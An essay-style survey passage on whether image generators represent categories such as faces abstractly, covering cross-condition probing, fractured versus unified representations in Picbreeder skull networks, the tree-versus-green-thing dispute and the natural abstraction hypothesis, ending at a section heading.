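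Suppose X is a small part of the world, inside a series of boundaries M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each enclosing the last. If X can affect things outside a boundary only by way of that boundary, the data-processing inequality gives

I(X; M₁) ≥ I(X; M₂) ≥ I(X; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

The information about X can't increase from one boundary to the next. Since it also can't fall below zero, the losses must eventually become negligible, and any information that remains at a great distance must pass between boundaries almost perfectly. Wentworth calls this the telephone theorem.

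In a photograph of a face, the direction of the head helps to predict the far ear, the shoulders and the shadow of the nose, while the exact arrangement of pores on one cheek doesn't help to predict anything elsewhere. A summary of what helps to predict distant parts of the picture would therefore include pose and lighting, which an invariant representation would leave out. This notion of abstraction suits a generator, which has to keep those parts consistent. Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea within a single picture by measuring how much information the rest of the image adds about a patch once its surroundings are known.

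However, the theorem concerns what there is to represent, and Wentworth said that the mathematics did not yet cover what a learning system would represent. The natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different systems converge on the same abstractions, goes beyond the theorem. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to work out such a summary for faces and look for it in an image generator.

### The cross-condition test

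*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines abstraction by a test that researchers can apply to any set of activations. A layer represents a variable abstractly if a linear classifier trained to identify it under some conditions also works under others. An ordinary probe is tested on new images of the same kinds it was trained on, whereas this cross-condition test uses kinds of image that were left out of training entirely.

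Two imaginary layers, each with two units, show the difference.

| Image | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a face | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Drawing of a face | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Photograph of an object | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Drawing of an object | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

An ordinary probe can identify faces perfectly in both layers. In layer A it can use the score r₁ + r₂ − 0.5, which is positive only for faces. But a probe trained only on photographs would give the second unit no weight, since that unit is always zero for photographs, and its score would be r₁ − 0.5. This probe classifies every drawing correctly in layer B, but in layer A it misses every drawn face and classifies only half of the drawings correctly, which is no better than chance.

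Bernardi and colleagues also measured the geometry behind this result with a "parallelism score", which measures how closely the steps from one category to another line up across conditions. In layer A, the step from an object to a face is (1, 0) for photographs and (0, 1) for drawings, so the two steps are at right angles. In layer B, both steps are (1, 0), so they are parallel. Radford, Metz and Chintala's arithmetic on a GAN's random inputs was an informal version of this test for smiling, because it can work only if the step from neutral to smiling is roughly parallel for women and men.

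Layer B's second unit still distinguishes drawings from photographs, so the layer represents faces abstractly while keeping information about style, which matters for generators.

In the original experiment, monkeys learned to hold or release a button in response to four images. The correct responses and rewards switched without warning between two sets of rules, called contexts. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. The eight combinations of image and context can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways, and an ordinary classifier could read nearly all 35 from each area. Far fewer passed the cross-condition test. After an image appeared, a classifier could read the context from one of the prefrontal areas with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition accuracy was at chance, so the context was easy to read there without being abstract in this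 sense.

Cross-condition accuracy for context, measured just before the monkeys responded to an image, fell by 7 to 11 percentage points on trials where they made mistakes. Ordinary accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points on average, but this fall was much more uncertain and not statistically significant. Bernardi and colleagues took this difference as evidence that the abstract format mattered for behaviour, but the similar size of the two falls makes the contrast less clear.

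They also trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. All 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four could be decoded from its second hidden layer, but only the two it was trained to output passed the cross-condition test. This suggests that the test can identify the categories a network was trained to use. An unconditional generator isn't trained to output categories, so there is less reason to expect "face" to pass.

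To run the test for faces, an experimenter would train a probe on frontal photographs of faces and of other things, then test it on profiles, drawings and statues. Each condition needs its own non-faces, such as drawings of houses and statues of hands. If every statue in the test showed a face, a probe that classified anything made of grey stone as a face would get a perfect score on statues. The experimenter should also vary the training condition, for example by training on drawings and testing on photographs, because the full measure averages over the possible choices of training and test conditions. Results for each condition matter as well as the average. Accuracies of 95% on profiles, 90% on drawings and 55% on statues average 80%, even though the probe nearly failed on statues.

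### Tests on image generators

No one seems to have published this test for faces on an image generator. Bonechi and colleagues effectively ran it for a different property by trying their probe for synthetic objects on a generator it hadn't been trained on. The probe did poorly, which suggests that Stable Diffusion's activations held that information mostly in a non-abstract form.

Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *What's in a Latent?*, used a collection that would suit a test on faces. It contains seven categories, including people, and shows each of them in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They recorded several networks' activations, grouped similar images automatically and compared the groups with the true styles and categories. Their measure was normalised mutual information,

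NMI(U, V) = 2·I(U; V) / (H(U) + H(V)),

where U is an image's group, V is its true style or category and H is entropy. A score of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

| Network | Match with style | Match with category |
|---|---|---|
| DiT (image generator) | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (image generator) | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 (trained to recognise objects) | 0.59 | 0.29 |
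| CLIP (trained to match captions with pictures) | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The two generators grouped pictures by style far more than by category, and ResNet-50 did too, though less strongly. On another collection, of household and office objects, ResNet-50 scored 0.08 for style and 0.59 for category, while Stable Diffusion scored 0.28 and 0.22. The balance between style and category therefore depends heavily on how different the styles are.

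These scores don't show whether a category is abstract. CLIP had the lowest score for category, although it is good at recognising the same kind of object in photographs and sketches. The imaginary layer B shows how this can happen. If its second unit had an activation of 5 for drawings instead of 1, automatic grouping would sort images by whether they were drawings or photographs, not by whether they showed faces, but a face probe trained on photographs would still classify every drawing correctly. Thomas and Ghadiyaram wanted features that capture style, to help a separate classifier work on styles that weren't in its training data.

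*Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024) examined maps of which parts of an image Stable Diffusion links to a word in the prompt. The maps picked out a cat in both a photograph and a sketch, and a koala in both a photograph and a white-on-black outline. This consistency is some evidence of an abstract representation. However, the prompt named the animal, so the text encoder supplied the category, and a few example images can't show how often the maps are right.

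Another kind of experiment tests whether a generator can draw what it hasn't seen. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), Sethi, Zeng and colleagues trained small diffusion models on simple shapes, with the required size, position, angle or number given as an input. Models trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels drew intermediate sizes correctly 97% of the time. They could also draw circles slightly outside that range, but all of them failed at radii of 27 pixels or more. When asked for a circle well outside the usual area, they sometimes drew several circles.

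Ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training learned to draw an arrow at any angle from 45° to 315°. Four could also draw it at all the angles missing from training, with an average error below 2°. Three had average errors of 8° to 15°, and the other three failed badly near 0°. The same design and data can therefore produce a general rule in one network but not in another, so a test on a single face generator wouldn't settle what that kind of generator learns.

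Sethi and colleagues also trained models on some combinations of properties, such as colour and shape, and tested them on other combinations. Training on more combinations helped more than training on more images of each. If this applies to faces, a million frontal photographs might produce a less abstract representation than a smaller collection that also includes profiles, drawings and statues.

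### Four hard cases

An upside-down face is still a face, so a component that stops responding to it is less invariant than one that keeps responding. It is also less abstract by Buckner's definition if the chosen tasks include upside-down faces. Under Wentworth's notion, the eyes still predict where the mouth is once the summary includes the face's orientation. The cross-condition test can include upside-down images as another condition. Zhao and colleagues counted recognition networks' difficulty with upside-down faces as human-like. By these standards, that difficulty limits abstraction, so a representation can become more human-like and less abstract at the same time.

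A socket that looks like a face is a harder case because it may not belong to the category at all. Invariance doesn't settle this, since someone must first decide whether replacing an eye with a hole should matter. Buckner's definition and the cross-condition test both depend on how the experimenter labels the socket. Wentworth's notion depends less on that label. A face predicts hair above it and a neck below, while a socket predicts a wall and perhaps a plug, so a good summary of the whole scene would distinguish them.

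The cross-condition test can help determine whether a network's face category includes animal faces. An experimenter could define one variable as "human face" and another as "any face", then test which generalises better from photographs to drawings, though both might pass. Surkov and colleagues' feature for the left part of faces was also active on animals, which suggests that at least part of SDXL Turbo's representation is broader than "human face".

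A scrambled face has the right parts in the wrong places. If pooling discarded all information about position, a network would respond to scrambled faces as strongly as to normal ones. Pooling over small neighbourhoods avoids this by preserving the rough arrangement of the parts. By Wentworth's standard, a scrambled face isn't an ordinary face, because one eye no longer predicts where the other parts are. Scrambled faces would be useful non-faces in the cross-condition test, because a probe that only detected eyes and mouths would misclassify them as faces.

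### A generator trained only on portraits

All four notions assume that a network deals with some things that aren't faces. A StyleGAN trained only on portraits doesn't. Let F be 1 if a generated image shows a face and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the activations of a hidden layer. If every image shows a face, F never varies, its entropy is zero and

I(F; r) ≤ H(F) = 0.

If a network generates only faces, no activation can carry information about whether an image shows a face during normal generation, because every image does. A component might be active for every image and necessary for drawing it, but nothing would show that it represented "face" rather than "photograph" or "object in the centre", since these would be equally constant.

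The category could still lie in the weights, which turn every random input into a face. They limit what the network can produce, much as Hume thought a general word brings only the right examples to mind. But a biscuit cutter also produces only one shape, without representing that shape as a category. A stronger claim would need evidence that the network treats faces and other things differently when it receives both. A denoiser can be tested this way because it takes images as input, which a GAN's generator doesn't.

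In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) took a diffusion model trained only on dogs' faces and ran it backwards to turn a picture into something close to pure noise, then forwards to recover the picture. This worked for human faces, churches and galaxies. A process without random steps should return roughly to where it started when run backwards and then forwards, so recovering a picture of a church doesn't mean that the model represented churches.

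A linear classifier could tell the noise patterns of dogs from those of human faces with 97% accuracy, and from those of churches with 99%. However, these patterns are noisy images rather than hidden-layer activations, and they kept faint visible traces of the original pictures, which the classifier may have used. There was also no sign that the model had grouped dog faces with human faces. The average dog pattern was 33.3 away from the average for human faces, 33.2 from the average for churches and only 26.0 from the average for bedrooms.

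Another result from Zhu and colleagues is better evidence that the weights contain something like a category. When they made the forward steps more random, a human face gradually came to look more like a dog's. The denoiser makes pictures look more like the category it learned from, even though it never had to distinguish that category from anything else.

Flow-based generators offer another way to look for a category in the weights. They use only reversible steps, so researchers can calculate the probability density they assign to any image, including one they would never generate. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a flow-based model called Glow on celebrities' faces and found that it assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers than to faces. The density therefore did not measure how face-like an image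 was.

Yet the same model draws faces, not house numbers. This is possible because a typical outcome need not be the most probable one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but almost every sequence has about 600 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore tested whether an image's density was typical of the training data. When Glow had learned only from faces, this test still couldn't reliably reject small pictures of animals and vehicles. Familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped less in two other kinds of generator. So, at least in some designs, weights that produce only faces may not provide a usable way to separate faces from other images.

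Unlike the presence of a face, smiling varies from one portrait to another. A portrait generator's activations can therefore carry information about smiling, and researchers have found directions that control it. A smile direction can represent this difference between portraits without representing the category "face", even though only faces smile. In the same way, a bathroom scale represents weight without representing the category "person", even if only people ever stand on it.

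### Representations and concepts

Some philosophers set a stricter standard, under which a thinker has a concept only if they can use it in thought. Gareth Evans made this precise in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) with the generality constraint. Someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for any property G they can conceive of, and that b is F, for any object b they can think about. For example, a person who can think that Anna is smiling and that Ben is asleep can also think that Ben is smiling.

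Many philosophers would say that an image generator fails this test because it doesn't have thoughts. It can draw Ben smiling, but a picture doesn't by itself assert that Ben is smiling, and an unconditional generator can't deny that claim or draw a conclusion from it. W. V. Quine's work suggests a further gap, because grouping things by similarity doesn't provide the notions of "the same face again", "another face" or "every face", which a thinker needs to reason about faces as individual things.

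Text-to-image models partly meet this requirement, because they can combine familiar elements in new ways, such as by drawing a sloth dressed as a professor, but they have done so unreliably. Sethi and colleagues tested eight pre-trained text-to-image models on simple shapes. None drew shapes at the requested size, and the best drew the right number only 58% of the time. Someone with the concepts "three" and "circle" should be able to combine them reliably. Newer systems may do better, but more reliable pictures still wouldn't show whether a system can use the category in reasoning.

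Failing the generality constraint doesn't rule out an abstract representation. Evans himself held that perception represents the world without requiring concepts. Buckner claims only that networks can represent categories, not that they have the kind of concept that needs shared, objective standards of correctness. A generator could therefore pass the cross-condition test for faces, and use the same direction to draw them in every style, without having the concept of a face in Evans's sense.

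## Whether a category is represented once or in fragments

A generator could use one mechanism for photographed faces and another for drawn faces, and its pictures might look the same as if it used one mechanism for both. The imaginary layer A was a small example of this. It had one unit for photographed faces and another for drawn ones, and only the probe combined them.

### Fractured and unified representations

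In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues suspect that this kind of division is common in trained networks. They call a representation unified if the network has one mechanism for each regularity and reuses it wherever the regularity applies, and fractured if several unconnected mechanisms do the same job in different contexts. They call a representation factored if independent things have separate mechanisms, and entangled if changing one thing also changes others. For example, units that control a person's hair colour might also alter the leaves in the background.

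A network could be fractured without being entangled if it had separate mechanisms for frontal faces and profiles, neither of which affected anything else. A network with a single mechanism for all faces that also changed the background would be entangled but not fractured.

Fracture also differs from having separate mechanisms for the parts of a face. The table shows how a researcher could tell these arrangements apart by turning off one component.

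| Arrangement | Component turned off | Effect on frontal faces | Effect on profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism for all faces | Faces | Disappear | Disappear |
| One mechanism for each part | Eyes | Lose their eyes | Lose their eyes |
| Fractured by viewing angle | Frontal faces | Disappear | None |

Bau and colleagues found that objects in GANs usually depended on several units. This doesn't show that the representations were fractured, because the units might have handled different parts of the object.

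### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues' main experiment used networks that are much simpler than an image generator, because each draws only one picture. The network receives the position of a pixel and returns its colour, and a program runs it once for every pixel. The inputs are the horizontal position x, the vertical position y, the distance d from the centre and a constant. A unit in the first hidden layer computes

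a = φ(w₁x + w₂y + w₃d + w₄),

where the w's are weights and φ is a fixed function. Later units do the same with the activations of earlier ones. Each unit therefore has one activation for every pixel, and a researcher can display these activations as an image.

Such a network can easily produce symmetry with a single mechanism. Some of its units use a bell-shaped function, φ(t) = 2e^(−t²) − 1. If one of these units receives only x, with a weight of 1, its activation is 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Later units that use only this activation and y will compute the same values on both sides of the picture, so the network can draw both eyes of a skull with the same units and weights.

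The first skull network came from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. Visitors saw 15 images, each drawn by a different small network, and chose one or more they liked. The program made random changes to the chosen networks, sometimes adding units or connections, and displayed the next 15 images. Visitors could publish their results for others to develop. The site set no target image, and people often changed direction when something unexpected appeared.

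Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a series of regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers and functions but random weights, and trained it to copy the skull image using gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the two networks drew effectively the same picture and differed only in their weights.

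### What the units and weights show

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Many units copy an earlier unit's activations, so the network has only 24 distinct patterns. Different units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network has many more patterns, most of them irregular patches of fine detail, and the two sides don't become symmetric until the output.

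Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed how wide the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. The picture nearly always remained a skull, and usually a symmetric one. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the skull in ways that had no obvious meaning. The researchers published examples that showed both networks at their best, and also released the full set.

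The evolved and trained networks showed the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem around the top of the fruit. The trained network entangled the stem with other features, so changing the apple's size also changed the stem, and changing the background colour changed the stem's colour.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was as well organised as the evolved one, but along directions that don't line up with its units. They redrew each layer's activations along the directions of greatest variation, and the patterns became only slightly more orderly. They also changed random combinations of weights, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of directions. The evolved network still produced meaningful variations and the trained one did not. Finally, they trained networks in which every hidden unit used the common rule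 of setting negative values to zero. These were also disorganised, so the unusual mixture of functions was not the cause.

The comparison of weights still favours the evolved network, because every generation on Picbreeder began with random changes to the weights. A network whose picture was ruined by such changes would probably have had few descendants. Training by gradient descent depended only on the current picture, so it did not favour weights that could change without ruining the skull. The images of the hidden units are better evidence about how each network draws the skull, although Kumar and colleagues judged them by eye.

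Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, turned the weight test into a score. They changed each non-zero weight by a set amount and asked a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is

number of weights that pass / number of non-zero weights.

This test measures robustness more directly than it measures whether the network represents the category once or in fragments. A weight that hardly affects the picture will always pass. A weight might also pass if it damages only the left half of a skull, even though the two halves have separate mechanisms.

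### Whether training has to produce fracture

Kumar and colleagues were careful not to blame gradient descent itself, and two later papers suggest that the outcome depends on how researchers use it. Do and colleagues retrained a Picbreeder network while keeping much of its original wiring, and the result was partly organised, with many symmetric units. They also trained densely connected networks, repeatedly removing units that closely resembled others in the same layer. In one case, this reduced the weights from 5,477 to 343 and made the remaining patterns clearer.

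On the skull, networks that Do and colleagues pruned in this way scored 0.05 with one training algorithm, and 0.12 and 0.18 with two better ones. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored 0. Which connections remained therefore mattered more than how many. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed for each picture.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed what the training rewarded. This group includes Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who also worked on the original skull experiment. They trained a small autoencoder alongside the network that drew the picture, and the drawing network learned to minimise

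error in the picture + λ × error in reconstructing the hidden activations,

where λ sets the strength of the second term. In one version, the autoencoder had to compress each unit's 65,536 activations, one for each pixel, into two numbers. It also received the unit's layer and type of function. The drawing network could reduce the second error only by making its units' patterns simpler or more alike. It couldn't do so by shrinking them, because a separate step rescaled the activations first.

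The successful networks had more symmetric units than one trained in the usual way, but they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The method did not always work, and the results depended partly on the random starting weights. One of the successful networks had regular patterns but also many redundant units, so regularity doesn't guarantee that a network represents each thing only once.

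The same method also made a network learn a general rule sooner. Sheppard and colleagues trained small transformers on half of the division problems in arithmetic that wraps around at 97. With an ordinary penalty on large weights, a network typically needed 98,000 steps before it could solve the other half. Adding the best version of their method reduced this to 8,000. But in another version, even an autoencoder with fixed random weights reduced it to 33,000, so some of the benefit may come from restricting how much the activations can vary.

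### AI agents in place of people

Kumar and colleagues attribute the evolved skull network's organisation partly to the order in which its features appeared. Its ancestors became symmetric early on and later developed a face-like arrangement of eyes and mouth, before any of them looked like a skull. The skull network inherited both features. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the finished picture, so it had no earlier stage at which to establish symmetry.

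*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of people. In each session, a model started from a published image or from random networks, selected parents for 20 generations and published one result. As on the original site, there was no target. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions.

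The agents explored less boldly than people had. They often published slight variations of the same image, whereas one series of human choices led from a face to an eye, a frog and finally a car. Earle and colleagues made the archive more varied by giving the agents different personalities.

One of the agents' images was a skull. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, an announcement by Sakana AI, which took part in the research, reports that this skull changed smoothly when the researchers disturbed its internal representation. The representation was less fractured than that of a skull trained by gradient descent, but its features were less cleanly separated than those of the human-evolved skull. One skull is not enough to establish how reliable this ranking is.

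The result suggests that a network can avoid some fracture without people choosing the images, but it doesn't show which part of the process is responsible. Both evolved skulls came from a search that had no fixed target and used an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually enlarges them. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same type of algorithm but set Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The networks that reproduced those images had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that the lack of a target matters too.

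### From one picture to many

None of these networks represents the category "skull", because each draws only one skull in normal use. The evolved network captures the symmetry of a single picture, not something that many skulls have in common. Varying the weights does produce other skulls, but only a researcher or a further round of evolution would make those changes.

Kumar and colleagues intended the picture as an analogy in which each pixel position stands for one input to a large model and the whole picture stands for everything the model can do. The left and right halves of the skull stand for two situations in which the same knowledge applies, such as counting bricks and counting apples. The analogy makes clear what fracture would mean in a large model, but it isn't evidence that large models are fractured.

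Training on a single picture may also make fracture unusually likely. Using the same mechanism for both eyes has no benefit as long as each pixel has the right colour. If the network had to draw thousands of skulls in different positions, separate mechanisms for every case would take up much more of its capacity. Kumar and colleagues suggest training networks on two skulls, then four, eight and eventually very many. They think the representation might become unified at some point, or that more examples might produce more fracture.

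Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues' experiment on portraits gives some reason to think that a network can represent faces once rather than in fragments, because their two denoisers drew matching faces after training on enough photographs. However, the two skull networks show that very different internal mechanisms can produce matching pictures, so each denoiser could still have had separate mechanisms for different kinds of face.

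Many image generators use convolutional layers, which also make one kind of fracture less likely. These layers process nearby values in the same way everywhere, so the network doesn't need to learn to draw an eye separately for each place in the picture. The skull networks also use the same weights for every pixel, but they receive the pixel's coordinates as inputs, so they can compute the left and right eyes in unrelated ways. A convolutional generator may still use different mechanisms to draw a frontal face and a profile, or a photograph and a drawing.

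### Evidence from larger models

Kumar and colleagues tested a large image generator, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025. They asked for an ape holding up a hand with one extra thumb, and all three images they presented were wrong. Two had two extra thumbs, and the third showed two hands that were each missing a finger. When they asked for a man instead of an ape, the model succeeded every time. They took this as a sign that the model had no general mechanism for adding a thumb to a hand.

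Other explanations are possible. The training images may have included many six-digit human hands but few six-digit ape hands, so the model could have learned what the human version looks like as a whole, without any mechanism for adding thumbs. The instruction might also have been lost between the language and image parts of the system. In any case, three images from a model that OpenAI has since replaced are weak evidence.

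A newer model could pass the test and still be fractured inside, so the hypothesis is hard to test from pictures alone. Sheppard and colleagues describe the evidence from inside language models as contradictory, and think researchers need better measures of fracture.

Interventions on image generators provide more direct evidence about entanglement. When Shen, Gu and colleagues adjusted the direction they used to edit age, their edits added glasses less often. The network could therefore change age and glasses at least partly independently, and some of the entanglement came from their choice of direction. A side effect is stronger evidence of entanglement in the network if no adjusted direction avoids it.

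Several sparse features for faces might reflect how a sparse autoencoder divided the activations, since repeated training runs can divide them differently. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a different way of finding structure in vision models. This method represents a rabbit with a small group of directions, in which the ears and the face occupy different places. In another example, a single group of directions tracks a walking wolf, its parts and its position. If such results hold for image generators, several sparse features could be fragments of one larger representation.

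### What fracture would mean for the category "face"

A generator with separate mechanisms for frontal faces, profiles and drawn faces could still represent the category once if an earlier component activated the right mechanism for each picture. Turning off that component would remove every kind of face, while turning off one of the later mechanisms would remove only one kind. The category would be represented once in the earlier layer and in fragments in the later one, so researchers who call a representation unified need to specify the layer.

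If no layer had such a component, it would be hard to say that the generator represented faces as a category, even if it drew every kind of face well. A probe might identify all the faces by combining the separate mechanisms, but the grouping would come from the probe's labels rather than the network. In a text-to-image model, the word "face" could activate all the mechanisms at once, so the text encoder might group them even if the denoiser didn't.

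Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to matter most when a network learns something new, because an improvement to one mechanism won't carry over to the others. Researchers could test for fracture by taking an unconditional generator trained on varied scenes, training it briefly on frontal photographs of people with green faces, and checking whether the profiles and drawn faces it generates also turn green. If they do and other things keep their colours, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism for faces. If people's hands turn green too, the shared mechanism is probably for skin.

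## Whether the network's category is the human one

A network could use a single representation for faces in every pose and style, and its category could still have different boundaries from the human one. The category might include electrical sockets, for example, or leave out people in masks. The same doubt arose early on about the tree units that Bau and colleagues found in GANs.

### "Tree" or "green thing"

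In an essay on AI alignment, Wentworth cited those units as a sign that networks learn human categories in a simple form. If a few units correspond to trees, perhaps a few units in a more advanced network would correspond to human values, and people could find those the same way. A reader objected that the units might represent "green things" instead. In the example picture with few trees, the grass had also turned rather brown. A unit that seemed to represent human values might instead represent smiles, or how often someone pressed a reward button, if those coincided with human values in the training data.

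Wentworth replied that the pictures came from a generative adversarial network, so if the generator treated any green thing as a tree, the discriminator should have learned to exploit this and reject its pictures. The reader agreed that a network that draws good trees must contain the concept of a tree somewhere. But the reader thought the concept might take a complicated, indirect form, and the units researchers had picked out might represent only greenness. Wentworth accepted that this was plausible.

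The concession seems right, because the discriminator evaluates only the finished picture. The tree units could supply the green while other units supply trunks and branches, and the result would still look like a tree. If nearly everything green in pictures of churches is a plant, training does little to make any unit distinguish trees from green cars.

### When two features always occur together

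The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a general version of this problem for theories of the mind. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light". Its causes alone don't determine which of these it represents. Landau and Keren (2026) apply this "disjunction problem" to neural networks in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, and argue that a correlation between activations and things in the world can't determine what the activations represent.

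A simple model shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose a unit's activation is

r = aT + bG,

where T is 1 for a tree and 0 otherwise, and G is 1 for something green and 0 otherwise. If every tree is green and nothing else is, then T = G in every picture and r = (a + b)T. A researcher can measure a + b as precisely as they like without learning anything about a or b separately. They need pictures in which the two features come apart.

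| Part of the picture | Unit for trees | Unit for green things |
|---|---|---|
| Leafy tree | Active | Active |
| Bare winter tree | Active | Inactive |
| Lawn | Inactive | Active |
| Green door | Inactive | Active |
| Brick wall | Inactive | Inactive |

Pictures of leafy trees and brick walls are useless for this purpose, however many there are. A researcher could instead generate many thousands of pictures and pick out the bare trees, lawns and green doors.

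Interventions would then show what the units contribute. If turning them off removed bare trees but left lawns green, they would represent something much closer to "tree" than to "green thing". If lawns turned brown and bare trees stayed, the units would represent "green thing", as the reader suspected. Another test would be to turn the units on in a winter scene, which might produce a bare tree, a leafy one or a green smear. Similar tests for faces could use hands, which have skin but no facial features, and marble statues, which have facial features but no skin.

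Landau and Keren favour another remedy, looking at what a state is for. On one family of theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that function comes from evolution. A difficulty for these theories is "Swampman", an imaginary exact copy of a person created accidentally by a lightning strike. The copy has no evolutionary history, so its brain states would represent nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea answers that such a being could acquire representations by learning from success and failure, and a trained network can do this too. What a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

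In a GAN, the later layers use the tree units in whatever way made the pictures more convincing during training. Using them to draw trunks, branches and leaves would support the reading that they represent trees, while using them only to colour things green would support "green thing". Ablating the units therefore gives evidence about what they represent as well as what they cause. But a unit's function can't always settle what its category includes. If training never required the network to treat trees and tall hedges differently, there may be no fact about whether the category includes hedges.

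### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth has a more general reason to expect networks to learn trees as people do. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world favours certain summaries, and that many kinds of mind and machine will learn them. *Natural Abstractions*, by Chan, Lang and Jenner, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction but not the movement of each hair, and most other creatures near the cat need the same information.

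Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of what those abstractions are. They also break the claim about similarity into parts. One is that different systems learn subsets of the same information. Another is that the abstractions are roughly discrete. Without this, one system could track a gear's speed ω and its temperature T separately, while another tracked only a mixture of them,

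aω + bT,

with any values of a and b. Both would use the same information, but there would be a continuous range of possible categories and no reason for two systems to choose the same one. The dispute over the tree units is similar, since a unit could represent any mixture of "tree" and "green".

Chan, Lang and Jenner cite several kinds of evidence for the hypothesis, including representations of trees in GANs and of human chess concepts in the game-playing program AlphaZero. People's ability to learn a new word from one or two examples also suggests that they already share most of the possible categories. But Chan, Lang and Jenner describe the evidence from neural networks as mixed. Separately trained vision networks often have similar features and circuits, yet one of the first studies of the question found that some features appeared in only one network. In a later study, networks with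 the same design learned the same mathematical task using different representations, even when they received the training data in the same order.

Their main criticisms were that the theorems didn't explain how a network would encode an abstraction, mostly concerned infinitely large systems, and hadn't been tested in any major experiments. Wentworth agreed with much of this and said encoding had become the main focus of the work.

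The hypothesis also allows for differences due to experience. Wentworth notes that people who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but would quickly recognise it as a distinct thing if they moved somewhere snowy. A generator trained on church photographs might likewise have a crude category for trees because few of the trees in those photographs are bare, and a better category after training on more varied pictures. On this view, a unit for "green thing" would reflect the training data and wouldn't refute the hypothesis.

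### Units that generators and recognition networks share

If categories come from the world, networks with different designs and tasks should have some of the same units. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) reports a search for such units in three GANs and five recognition networks. Of the recognition networks, one was trained with captions, one with category labels and three with neither. The researchers generated 1,600 images with a GAN, gave them to the recognition networks and compared the activations of every pair of units across all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. After grouping similar units, they typically found around 50 shared concepts.

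For pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, the patterns the method found included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, outlines, shading and skin tone. The method used no preset list of categories, so it could find patterns that Bau and colleagues' segmentation network had no label for.

The tree units needed the kind of test that researchers ran on one shared unit, which was active on red hats. To find out what the unit represented, the researchers searched for random inputs that would make the GAN reproduce its pattern of activity, and got images of various red things. The unit therefore represented "red", not "hat".

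Another shared concept seemed to be a dog's tongue. In one picture the tongue wasn't visible, but the matching units in a GAN and a recognition network were both active where it would normally be. The researchers attributed this to the context in which tongues usually appear. Two networks can therefore share a category that differs from the human one, because they learned from pictures in which the same things appear together. If green and trees went together in both networks' training data, the networks could also share a unit for green things.

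The researchers couldn't get the method to work on diffusion models. They suspected that the outcome of each step depended more on the noisy image than on any particular unit. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, had more success with diffusion models that produce an image in one step, including a version of FLUX.2 with 4 billion weights. They compared these models with recognition networks on 50,000 generated images, using a stricter rule that matched two units only if each was the other's closest match.

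Larger networks shared more units, but the number grew more slowly than the networks did. It followed

number of shared units = c × (number of units)^α,

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. When the researchers scrambled which positions in the images they were comparing, they found only about 20 to 100 matches.

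Dravid and colleagues explain this pattern as competition for space. The features that most reduce a network's errors get their own units, which makes them easy to match across networks. Less useful features share units, and each network combines them differently. In line with this, a language model that looked at each unit's top 20 images found a single clear subject more often for units that matched across networks than for others, and the gap was wider in larger networks. "Face" is a common and useful category, so it would be a good candidate for its own unit. But the researchers did not test faces separately, and top images can make units look more selective than they are. The generators also received category labels or prompts, so some of the agreement could come from the human categories in those labels and prompts.

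### Whether whole networks converge

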